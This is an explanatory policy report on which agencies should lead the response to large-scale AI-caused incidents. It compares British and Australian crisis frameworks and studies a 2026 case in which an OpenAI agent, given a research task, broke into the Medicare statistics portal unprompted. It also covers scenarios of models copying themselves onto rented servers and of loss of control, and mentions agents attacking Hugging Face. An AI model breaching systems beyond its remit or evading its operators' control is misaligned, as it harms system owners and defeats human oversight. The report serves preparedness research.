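# Who Leads and Who Plans When AI Systems Cause a Large-Scale Incident

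## What leading the response to an AI-caused incident involves

An AI-caused incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour is a main cause of the harm, whether somebody misused the system, it was faulty or it acted without instruction. Many such incidents need no government response. For example, if a shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not offer, the shop pays the customer. An incident is large-scale when its effects exceed what one locality or one sector regulator, such as the authority that supervises banking, health or energy, can handle. For floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks of that size, governments usually make one organisation, the lead body, responsible for directing or coordinating the response. Supporting bodies are the agencies that work under its coordination, each within its own powers. In most countries no law or plan yet names a lead body for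 an AI-caused incident, and choosing one is difficult because leading the response involves several different jobs.

### Planning, directing and holding the powers

Emergency managers divide their work into phases. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis manual for its ministries, lists eight, five of which matter most for the question of who leads. Anticipation means scanning for new risks. Prevention means making an emergency less likely or less harmful. Preparation means writing plans and building the capabilities they require. Response deals with the immediate effects, and recovery with rebuilding afterwards. The other three phases are assessing the risks, testing the arrangements and learning from what happened. Other countries divide the work differently. China's Emergency Response Law has four phases, one of which is monitoring and early warning, according to *Frontier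 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

A country can assign these phases to different organisations, as Britain does. For a severe flood in England, councils, emergency services and health bodies have the local planning duty, which requires them to write, rehearse and update a contingency plan. The plan settles before the event who decides, who acts and with what powers. The environment ministry leads the national response, and the ministry for local government leads the recovery once the water has gone down. If existing law proves too weak, the lead department drafts emergency regulations, but the King in Council or a senior minister makes them, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, as the UK government explains in the manual's appendices. The UK government's official list of lead departments, *The Roles of Lead Government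 Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2024), has separate columns for the department that assesses a risk, the one that prepares and responds, and the one that leads recovery.

Planning for an incident, directing the response and holding the legal powers can fall to three different bodies. This probably does little harm in a flood, because everyone involved has dealt with one before, but it is more of a problem in an AI incident. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud servers. It asks who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers would be needed to stop it. Each question can have a different answer, or none.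 An agency with an excellent plan but no power to order a cloud provider to shut down servers can only request that it do so.

### Stopping the source and handling the damage

Responding to an AI-caused incident involves two jobs at once. The first is to stop the system at its source by shutting it down, cutting its network access or revoking the passwords and keys it uses. Staff at the developer that trained the model, the cloud provider that hosts it and the company that deployed it can do this, perhaps with a national cyber agency helping to trace the system. The second job is to handle the damage, which falls to sector regulators, emergency services and local authorities. They have to keep hospitals open, get payments moving again and tell the public what to do. Cyberattacks are a closer comparison than floods, in which emergency managers deal almost entirely with damage because they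 can't stop the rain.

Several firms share responsibility for the AI system that causes an incident. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for frameworks that set out how model developers, platform providers and the businesses that deploy a model hand an incident over to one another. It also calls for clear authority, agreed in advance, to take disruptive steps such as isolating machines, pausing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or disabling applications. This advice is for organisations, and it leaves open who in government may order such steps when the companies hesitate.

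The two jobs can also conflict. Suppose a malfunctioning AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) runs in the same data centre as the patient records of forty hospitals. The cyber agency would want to take the data centre offline immediately, while the health ministry would want to keep it running until the wards have switched to paper. Both are right about their own job, and a lead body has to overrule one of them.

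Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes an extreme version of this conflict over when to restore systems. He separates containment, which stops the incident by denying the AI system the computers, networks and power it depends on, from recovery, which restores society afterwards. Between the two, responders confirm that the threat is gone, because lifting containment too early would let the incident resume. But containment also does damage. Switching off a region of a cloud provider's servers affects every customer there, and the most extreme measures on his scale, in which the authorities shut down power and production, would disrupt medicine, food and water for what he thinks could be billions of people. His framework is conceptual, designed for catastrophes, and untested. The same conflict can arise in smaller incidents, such as when a bank wants its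 systems back by Monday but investigators are not yet sure what the agent left behind.

The jobs involved suit different lead agencies. A cyber agency has staff who can talk to the developer's engineers, but it has little reach into hospitals or council offices. A health or interior ministry has that reach, but usually nobody who could judge whether the developer's account of the problem is true. Proposals tend to reflect whichever job they were written to address. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early study of American readiness, recommends three steps for the first 48 hours after warning signs of runaway AI progress: halt the system's development, secure its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and convene AI and national security experts. All three steps deal with the source of the problem, and none involves emergency managers, which makes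 sense because in that scenario the government acts before anyone gets hurt.

Responders sometimes cannot stop an incident at its source. Once someone steals a model's weights or a company publishes them, copies can run anywhere and, as Wasil and colleagues point out, no government can "unrelease" them. Responders can then only handle the damage and persuade other states to help. A choice of lead that made sense while a single company could still shut the model down may make little sense a few days later.

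### Misuse, malfunction and control incidents

Existing bodies would claim some AI-caused incidents without much argument. It depends on the kind.

When a person misuses an AI system to cause harm, which agencies claim the lead depends on what that person did with it. If criminals use a model to break into a power company, the cyber agency and the police will treat it as a cyberattack. If somebody uses one to design a pathogen, the health authorities will handle the outbreak while police and intelligence services look for the culprit. Few people would think of creating a new lead because the tool was an AI model. A pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, who rated which capabilities a government could field at short notice in four classes of AI crisis, gives this some support. They found that existing institutions could partly absorb the biological and cyber scenarios. The evidence is limited,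 because the research team did the rating itself, covered 13 of 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. The team describes its results as tentative.

In a malfunction, there is no attacker, and the system does its assigned work badly. For instance, a hospital's triage software might send urgent cases to the back of the queue, or a trading system might misprice everything it sells. The sector regulator is the natural choice to lead the response, because it already supervises the hospital or the bank and can order it to stop using the product. Historically, most incidents have been malfunctions. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, cites a 2021 count of 169 incidents reported in the media since 1988, 95% of which involved no attacker. The share today could be quite different, because the count predates today's agents and public access to capable models, and press reports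 miss any attack in which nobody noticed the use of AI.

A control incident is an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that breach the limits set for it and that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. For example, an agent told to test one company's defences might break into another company. No existing body handles such incidents as part of its ordinary work. The victim would see an intrusion, so the cyber agency would probably respond first. The police would look for a suspect and might find only an engineer who gave a reasonable instruction. The developer may be the only party that can explain what happened, but it also has the most to lose from explaining it.

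Loss of control is the most severe kind of control incident, in which people can no longer reliably constrain or stop an AI system. Experts define it differently. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, uses a broader definition that covers any case where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately. The choice of definition affects when a trigger is met, a trigger being the condition fixed in advance that activates a plan or passes the lead to another body. A plan that used the narrow definition as its trigger would stay inactive through nearly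 every control incident a government is likely to face, while one that used the broad definition could be activated fairly often.

Existing arrangements seem to help least here. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities with no substitute for any of them, so lacking even one could make the response fail. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about an AI crisis, "Robot Insurgency", which put the decision before a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. The designers chose that forum, so the exercise shows only where some specialists expect such a crisis to be handled.

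One kind of incident can also turn into another. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a foreign state steals a powerful model, which is a straightforward security matter, and then loses control of it because the state lacks the necessary safeguards. Whoever led the response to the theft would then be leading the response to a loss of control.

### Assigning a lead by cause or by effect

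Governments have two common ways of deciding who leads. Assignment by cause gives the lead to the body that knows the hazard. In Britain, for example, the environment ministry leads the response to a flood whether the water has filled houses, closed a railway or cut off a hospital. Assignment by effect gives the lead to the body responsible for whatever has stopped working. The British Treasury makes policy on financial services, so it also leads when critical financial services are disrupted, such as in a bank outage, whether a power cut or a failed upgrade caused it.

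The bombing of a bank's data centre could be classified by its cause, as terrorism, or by its effect, as a bank outage. In Britain, if officials suspect terrorism, the Home Office (the interior ministry) leads the immediate operational response without needing proof.

In an AI incident, each approach has a different weakness. A lead agency chosen by cause, such as a technology ministry or a cyber agency, would know what to ask the developer, but it can take over only once somebody has recognised that AI is the cause. An agency chosen by effect can start within minutes, since everyone can see that payments have stopped, but it deals only with payments. If the same model has also disrupted ambulance dispatch, a different ministry handles that, and no agency is specifically responsible for stopping the model.

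### Where AI incidents strain these assignments

The first signs of an AI-caused incident tend to look like an ordinary outage. If a hospital's booking system stops, the cause could be a faulty update, ransomware, or a maintenance agent that deleted a live database after mistaking it for a test copy. The hospital's technicians will sensibly assume it was the update. A suspicion rule like the one for terrorism would help, but responders have no agreed sign on which to base suspicion. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs.

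The effects of an AI-caused incident can also cross sectors. In July 2024, a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and paralysed financial firms in many countries. Transport, health and finance ministries each had their own incident that day, and all were waiting for the same supplier's engineers. No AI was involved, but a fault in a widely used AI model would spread in the same way. Wasil and colleagues asked the US government to divide responsibilities more clearly because, they argued, AI risks could cascade across departmental boundaries.

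A few companies hold the technical knowledge. Somani and colleagues note that detection relies largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, some employees see the danger early and would be willing to warn the government, but they do not know whom to call. Governments have mostly asked companies for help. The American cyber agency CISA, for example, published a playbook explaining how AI companies can voluntarily share information about incidents. This may work well when the company is a victim, but it works less well when the company's own product is the source, because the lead body then depends on the firm under suspicion for nearly everything it knows.

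Finally, the source of the incident may be abroad. An agent might disrupt ports in one country from servers in another, while the company that built it has its headquarters in a third. The port authority could disconnect its own machines but couldn't shut down the agent. Mengesha and colleagues observe that computing power is easier to cut off where the computers are, so most countries would have to ask a foreign government or company to act. According to Gruetzemacher, a system that has entrenched itself across borders can be dealt with only if states coordinate or one of them violates the sovereignty of others.

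*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) attributes two of that year's incidents with autonomous agents partly to poor coordination among the organisations responsible. As a precedent for a coordinated response, it describes how Israeli and Jordanian responders once rehearsed an earthquake together and developed a joint procedure for it. The paper proposes the same structure for AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators, with a common definition of what to report, a preserved record of the evidence, and agreed terms for letting outsiders examine it. However, the earthquake exercise involved a hazard that neither side had caused or owned. In an AI incident, one government may ask another to shut down a leading company's product, which requires more than agreeing on a shared procedure.

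## The Medicare portal breach in Australia

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it exactly three months later. This was a control incident because OpenAI had given the agent a research task and nobody had told it to break into anything. It did little damage, but it is worth studying because the government's emails and text messages about it are public. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of them in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used them to reconstruct the response day by day.

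### What the agent reached

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it got past the access blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures on the public health insurance scheme. Several press reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. The agent read public and non-public files and wrote some files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

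Press reports differ on how many systems were involved. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of press coverage, reports that the agent accessed three government websites. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, presenting the government's review in November, said the incident involved one, the Medicare portal. The confusion probably dates from September, when he said the agent may also have interacted with three other sites, those of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. His deputy, Richard Marles, called those contacts "entirely normal" visits to public information, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. So the agent broke into one system and visited three more. But "entirely normal" seems inaccurate for one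 of those visits, because in Information Age's later timeline the agent turned to the Medicare portal only after trying and failing to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare.

### The 83 days before anyone told Australia

For the first few weeks, neither OpenAI, whose agent breached the portal, nor Services Australia, which administers Medicare, noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, in a review of billions of past agent runs. The company had begun looking for this kind of misbehaviour after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A reporting duty, a contact point or a lead body would not have shortened the delay, because neither organisation knew there was anything to report.

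OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days, until 10 September, before telling Australia. The explanation for this delay is that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and both said they would welcome a law requiring notification, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

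OpenAI clearly had a way to reach senior ministers, so a missing contact point doesn't explain those weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in California in early September, about a week before the company notified the government, though Altman may not have known about the breach by then. OpenAI later conceded that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

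### Nine days inside the government

At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI's security team emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The email outlined what the model had done and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff found it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during what the agency calls a daily sweep of the inbox.

The 35-hour delay was mostly due to a missing contact point. An inbox like this works for a volunteer who reports a website bug and can wait for someone to read the message, but it is much less suitable for a developer reporting an intrusion by its own model. The government had apparently not told developers to write anywhere else. The agency also fell slightly short of its own practice, since checking the inbox on Thursday afternoon would have caught the email.

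Four days passed before the agency told anyone outside about the report. Its cybersecurity team began initial validation after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, and its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives an early warning that day. On Tuesday the agency's penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, helped confirm the flaw. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact. At 5.26 p.m. it informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that handles the technical side of cyber defence, and at 6 p.m. it took the portal offline.

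This delay also reflects a missing duty to report, in this case between agencies rather than on the company. Services Australia had no clear instruction to pass on an unconfirmed report, so it confirmed the report first. The portal stayed online with a known flaw for more than five days after OpenAI's email. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that AI had cut the usual time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Head Topics gives no source for his figure, but even if the true time were ten times longer, about 100 hours, five days would still have been too long.

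From Wednesday 16 September the Signals Directorate was working with Services Australia, and it had contacted OpenAI's Australian team. On Thursday McDonald briefed Gallagher's advisers in what he had planned as part of a regular catch-up, and the minister asked for an urgent formal meeting. That day the directorate helped schedule a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for Tuesday 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had first offered a briefing.

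By Friday, the minister's office was also worried about publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents overseas and, according to news reports, had promised to publish any that were ready for disclosure within six business days. A staff member asked McDonald whether the Medicare breach would be among them. He later texted that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about it without the government's consent. A submission to the minister that evening described the breach as low impact and without regulatory implications, but noted the heavy media interest in AI incidents.

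On Saturday 19 September, Gallagher's team told the offices of Albanese, Marles and four other members of the government about the breach. The National Office of Cyber Security, which is part of the Department of Home Affairs, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, Lieutenant General Michelle McGuinness, also learned of it that day. At 4.24 p.m. somebody in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether his agency had brought in the AI Safety Institute, the government's team for testing AI models. It had not, and McDonald answered that the work so far had concentrated on the breach as a cyber incident. He offered to contact the institute the following week. The minister's office suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

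During these last four days, two agencies were each talking to OpenAI, a third body that could have assessed the model knew nothing, and it was still undecided who would tell the public. This happened even though Australia had a lead for cyber incidents, the Coordinator, who was among the last to hear about the breach.

### Who leads under the crisis framework

The *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2024) gives each listed hazard a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official in that agency who runs the coordination. The coordinating agency is a lead body in the sense used here, and it must also have a national plan for its hazard. Its lead role is mostly limited to coordination, because other ministers and agencies keep their own legal powers throughout. The amount of coordination depends on the incident's severity,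 which is ranked in four tiers. The coordinating agency only provides support at the lowest tier and coordinates the response at the middle two. At the highest tier, the National Emergency Management Agency takes over coordination.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists 13 hazards, ranging from livestock disease to space weather. For cyber incidents, the Minister for Cyber Security is the lead minister, the National Cyber Security Coordinator is the senior official, and the National Office of Cyber Security coordinates the response. The plan is the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan*. The definition of a cyber incident covers unwanted or unexpected events that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. It does not require an attacker or intent, so the Medicare breach clearly meets it.

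AI is not on the list. For a "novel or ambiguous hazard", one that nobody anticipated and no existing plan covers, the emergency agency leads by default until officials agree on a more suitable lead. They are supposed to choose based on where the effects mainly fall, whereas most listed hazards are assigned by cause. If several hazards strike at once and their consequences converge, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet works with the emergency agency and others to pick a coordinator. This would probably happen if one faulty model disrupted hospitals and ports on the same day. The framework excludes crises that governments manage mainly through policy, including financial ones, so an AI-caused market collapse might fall outside it.

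Before the breach, the government had committed in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to handling AI incidents within the existing framework. It said it was preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and evaluating how AI harms fit into the framework. In 2025, according to Region (2026), the government also dropped plans for ten mandatory guardrails on AI, and it scrapped a planned expert advisory body a few months after announcing it. Adding a hazard to the list should be fairly easy, because a committee of senior officials reviews the list every year and no law has to change. When the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet revised the framework in September 2025, it made only minor administrative updates.

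The cyber hazard was already on the list, but the cyber lead still heard late because the breach did not trigger the framework. The department designed the framework for crises, which it defines as events that need an immediate response from the national government outside its ordinary business. Services Australia had rated the breach as low impact and was dealing with it as ordinary business. That rating was right about the damage, since the agent's run was long over, nobody had lost personal data, and the portal held statistics. But the breach was important because of its cause, which the rating did not reflect. The department's definition of a crisis also mentions events that affect public trust in government. Somebody could have argued for escalation on that ground, but nobody seems to have done so before the weekend.

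The AI Safety Institute's case is different because it had no place in the hazard list and no designated role in a cyber response, so Services Australia did not skip a step by leaving it out. The gap here is closer to a missing lead, because no agency had the job of working out why a developer's model had acted outside its limits and whether it was likely to do so again.

### The rapid review and the planned regulator

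Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email, and ordered a rapid review led by his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Terms of Reference* lists the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia as collaborators, so the bodies involved in the response helped to assess it. The department asked only whether Australia's arrangements were fit for "a cyber incident involving AI", which left out AI-caused incidents that involve no breach of a computer system. By 29 September, without waiting for the review, the government had ordered departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported.

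The department published 18 recommendations on 10 November, and the government accepted all of them. They appear modest on lead responsibility, and none of those that EconoTimes and Head Topics describe names a lead body for AI-caused incidents. Under the recommendations, agencies responsible for national crisis plans should consider how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover, and report their findings and any proposed changes by the end of 2026. Agencies will also get clearer rules about when to report and escalate a cyber incident, which addresses the four days that Services Australia spent checking.

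Recommendation 3 is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of cyber incidents caused by agents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. It sets no start date, and the reporting deadline is still unclear. Albanese presented reporting more firmly, as a requirement to be included in an AI bill due in parliament in 2027. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. National AI standards due by the end of 2026 are meant to specify how companies should notify the government.

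A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI waited after finding the breach. Whether it would also have shortened the 54 days before that depends on when the deadline starts to run. If it runs from the company's discovery of an incident, OpenAI's would have started only in August, and a company that never searched its old training runs would have had nothing to report. OpenAI found this breach because it searched, and a reporting law without some duty to monitor could discourage companies from searching, although the protection for timely reports works against this.

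The planned regulator might create that duty. Albanese said it would oversee security controls throughout the development and deployment of AI systems, identify serious risks, run its own evaluations of models and impose significant penalties. He announced it with the review, but EconoTimes does not list it among the review's proposals, so it may be the government's own addition.

The regulator would fill a gap that Australian specialists had pointed out a year before. In August 2025 the charity Good Ancestors published a stress test of Australian law, in which 64 experts in AI and public policy judged how well existing rules would handle five threats from AI. The vast majority found the law inadequate for all five. Greg Sadler, the lead author, said in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that nobody disputed the medicines regulator's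 responsibility for AI in medical devices, or the aviation regulator's for AI in aircraft, but that "no one is in charge" of the risks of general-purpose models. The press release is the charity's own summary of the views of experts it recruited, and the charity campaigns for an Australian AI act. One of the report's warnings came close to what happened ten months later. The experts described an agent that pursues goals its user never set and commits crimes the user did not authorise, without its developer being held responsible.

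After the breach, the AI evaluation researcher Rebecca Johnson similarly complained in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models. Australia did have an AI Safety Institute to test models and an Office of AI, created in July 2026, to oversee the design of national standards, but both were new and neither supervised developers. The regulator Albanese announced would supervise developers before an incident, but his announcement did not put it in charge of directing the response to one.

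The review asks for options on criminal liability rather than a new law. The Attorney-General's and Home Affairs departments are to work with the Australian Federal Police on penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. They will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by their models. Prosecutors would presumably not have to prove under this offence that anyone intended the intrusion. Head Topics reported that the agent had broken no current law, but the police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. As a result, nobody has tested whether Australia's existing computer offences could apply to a developer in OpenAI's position.

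### Whether an AI category would have helped

Emily Grundy and Sadler, both of Good Ancestors, had proposed a different remedy in February 2026, four months before the breach. In *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too*, they argued that the government should list AI incidents as a separate hazard in the crisis framework and write a dedicated plan. Their model was China's national emergency plan, which names AI. The article appeared in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, and Open Forum reprinted it as *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*.

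They mainly argue that Australia would otherwise treat every AI crisis as a cyber incident, and the category doesn't fit. When a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, no computer system has lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. When a model escapes its operator and copies itself, they write, the harm comes from autonomous behaviour rather than from a compromised system. The first example is stronger, although the health department would still lead the response to any outbreak. The second is less clear, because a model's spread onto other people's machines without permission would meet the definition of a cyber incident on each of them.

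Under the proposed plan, Australia's emergency managers would meet AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts before a crisis. The plan would specify who may authorise steps such as restricting access to a model or rolling back a service. It would set up lines of communication with other countries, especially the United States, and officials would rehearse it in the national exercise programme. Grundy and Sadler also want critical infrastructure law to cover large AI computing providers, so that the government's emergency powers apply to them.

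The Medicare breach is a fair test of the proposal, and the result is unfavourable. Australia received nothing for the first 83 of the 92 days between the breach and the messages to the Prime Minister's office. Listing a hazard gives duties to government agencies but not to a company in California, so it would not have shortened that delay. At most, OpenAI might have written sooner if it had known Australian officials better, but it was already meeting ministers.

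A plan of the kind Grundy and Sadler describe could have saved the day and a half that OpenAI's message sat in an inbox, because OpenAI would have had a number to call. It might also have brought in the AI Safety Institute within hours. It is doubtful that it would have shortened the rest of the remaining nine days. The breach already had a minister, a coordinator and a plan under the cyber category, and the coordinator still heard nothing until the ninth day. An AI category with the same threshold would have failed too, because officials would also have rated the breach low under that category.

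Under the review's approach, every plan owner would instead consider AI as a possible cause of its own hazard. The advantage is that each department would prepare in a field it knows, the health department for an AI-assisted outbreak and the energy department for an AI-caused blackout. But no department would be specifically responsible for the source of the incident, and if an incident falls under several plans, someone would still need to deal with the developer on behalf of all of them. A separate AI plan would handle this better.

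For an incident this small, the wording of the trigger matters more than the list. A rule requiring Services Australia to call the Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute as soon as a developer reports that its agent has entered a government system, however slight the damage, would have prevented most of the nine-day delay. The government could put that rule in an AI plan or, equally, add it to its existing cyber plan.

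## Lead departments in the United Kingdom

Like Australia, the United Kingdom has an official list of which body leads on each type of emergency, and neither list includes AI. The British list covers 46 types, from drought to strikes by prison staff. The version in force appears to be that of 18 August 2023, which was still being published in June 2026 by the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments. The UK government acknowledges that the list leaves out a few risks for reasons of national security. A secret entry for AI is therefore possible, but nothing ministers have said in public suggests one. Officials facing an AI-caused incident would have to fit it into an existing entry or fall back on a rule for emergencies with no obvious lead.

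### What a lead department does

The Cabinet Office designates each lead department, usually the one that already makes policy on the subject and has the expertise. The lead's duties cover every phase from anticipation to recovery. Before an emergency, they include working out how bad a plausible worst case would be, and writing and rehearsing plans. The planning duty comes with the designation, so nobody is obliged to plan for a risk that has no lead department.

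Once an emergency starts, the lead department writes a plan for that emergency, collects reports from the ground, informs the public and answers to Parliament for the response, according to the Amber Book, the UK government's crisis manual. It coordinates other ministries but does not command them. It decides which of them need to be involved and agrees with them on who does what, and each deals with the consequences in its own sector. If the mobile networks fail, for instance, the department responsible for telecommunications leads, but the health department has to work out how hospitals will call in their doctors.

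The lead can change between response and recovery, as it does in floods. After a chemical attack in England, the Home Office leads the response and the environment department leads the recovery, presumably because decontaminating land takes different skills from finding a suspect. The lead can also change during a response if the main problem changes. The Amber Book gives the example of a fuel shortage that causes public disorder. Similarly, if an AI system caused a hospital outage, the health department would lead at first, but the lead might change once investigators found the same faulty agent in the payment system.

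Councils and the emergency services handle most emergencies locally, without central government. A lead department steps in when the effects are too large or too complex for them. COBR, the central crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, sits above the lead department. The Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's staff on whether to convene it. The guiding thresholds include effects that cascade across sectors, a problem that exceeds the lead department's capacity or policy tools, and a rare event that differs substantially from planning assumptions. A large-scale AI-caused incident would probably meet all of these.

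COBR mainly adds a way for ministers to make decisions together. They could, for example, settle a dispute between a cyber agency and the health department over whether to take a data centre offline. They would also work from one agreed account of the facts, compiled by officials from the departments' reports. But COBR gives nobody new legal powers, because departments keep their existing responsibilities under the Amber Book.

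### Which entries an AI-caused incident could fall under

The Cabinet Office assigned some entries by cause and others by effect. These are the ones that an AI-caused incident seems most likely to fall under, with the leads for England where the devolved governments have their own:

| Type of emergency | Lead for the response | Lead for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of telecommunications | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The same |
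| Disruption of financial services | Treasury | The same |
| Disruption of electricity, gas and fuel | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | The same |
| Disruption of government services | No single lead; the Cabinet Office supports the response | The same |
| Malicious chemical or biological release | Home Office, or the environment department if the target is the water supply | Environment department |
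| Natural outbreak or accidental laboratory release | Department of Health and Social Care | The same |

The entries for critical sectors cover disruption from any cause, explicitly including cyberattacks and major software failures, so the Treasury could start responding to a bank outage before anyone knew that AI was involved. If the AI model behind the outage also disrupted the phone networks, the science department would lead on those, and neither department would clearly be responsible for dealing with the model's developer.

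For the two biological entries, the lead department depends on intent. The Home Office leads if somebody uses an AI model to design a pathogen and releases it, and the health department leads if a laboratory's AI agent mishandles a sample and a pathogen escapes. In the first days of an outbreak, officials may not know which has happened. Health is devolved, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would each lead on an accidental release in their territory. Telecommunications and finance each have one lead department for the whole UK.

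The list is also getting old. It still assigns flood recovery to the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, which has since changed its name. The telecommunications entry may also be out of date, because by October 2026 the government had a cyber minister in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

The entry for government services is the weakest, because nobody in particular leads the response and the Cabinet Office only supports it. On the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, for example, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, detected an attempt to break into its systems and took a range of services offline as a precaution. Payments continued. The department investigated with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, according to The Korea Times'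 *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The department seems to have led its own response, with specialist help.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attack was "AI-enabled". Downing Street was more cautious in its written statement, saying only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that nobody had explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the intrusion itself. On this evidence it was a case of misuse, and the existing cyber bodies handled it much as they would have handled any other cyberattack. The Prime Minister's office had found no sign that the attacker had targeted other departments. If five ministries had gone offline together, it would have been much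 less practical to leave each one to lead its own response.

### The cyber plan and incidents without an attacker

The UK government has a separate plan for cyber incidents that affect several departments, the *Government Cyber Incident Response Plan (G-CIRP)*. It sets out who does what, whom a department must notify, and how departments should write their own cyber plans so that the plans fit together. The G-CIRP operates within a broader national framework for managing cyber incidents, which the Cabinet Office provides on request.

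It is unclear whether the plan covers an incident with no attacker. The government publishes only a summary, which refers to "cyber incidents" without defining them, and the full 51-page plan is behind a login. By contrast, Australia's published definition includes unintended events.

Officials do seem to consider both attacks and non-malicious failures. Michael Brunton-Spall, deputy director of the Government Cyber Unit, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in April 2026 that failures of digital systems do immediate harm whether the cause is an attack or a "non-malicious outage" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He also said that responsibility for cyber risks had been unclear across government, and he presented the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 as the remedy, with stronger rules on who is accountable. His remark about outages described the risk in general,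 not the scope of the plan.

The definition would matter more in some control incidents than in others. Suppose an outside developer's agent breaks into a ministry's network without instructions, as happened in Australia. The ministry would see an intrusion and could use the cyber plan from the first hour, even if investigators later found no human attacker behind it. But if the ministry's own AI agent deleted thousands of benefit claims while tidying up a database, there would be no break-in, and staff could reasonably treat it as an IT failure and notify nobody outside the department. Cyber specialists would hear about such cases early only if the plan explicitly included them. Even then, the plan would help only with the government's own systems, not those of a bank or a port.

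### When no department is the obvious lead

If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on the most suitable one. Until a lead department is confirmed, the Cabinet Office coordinates the central response, leading where necessary. The UK government expects this to happen only rarely.

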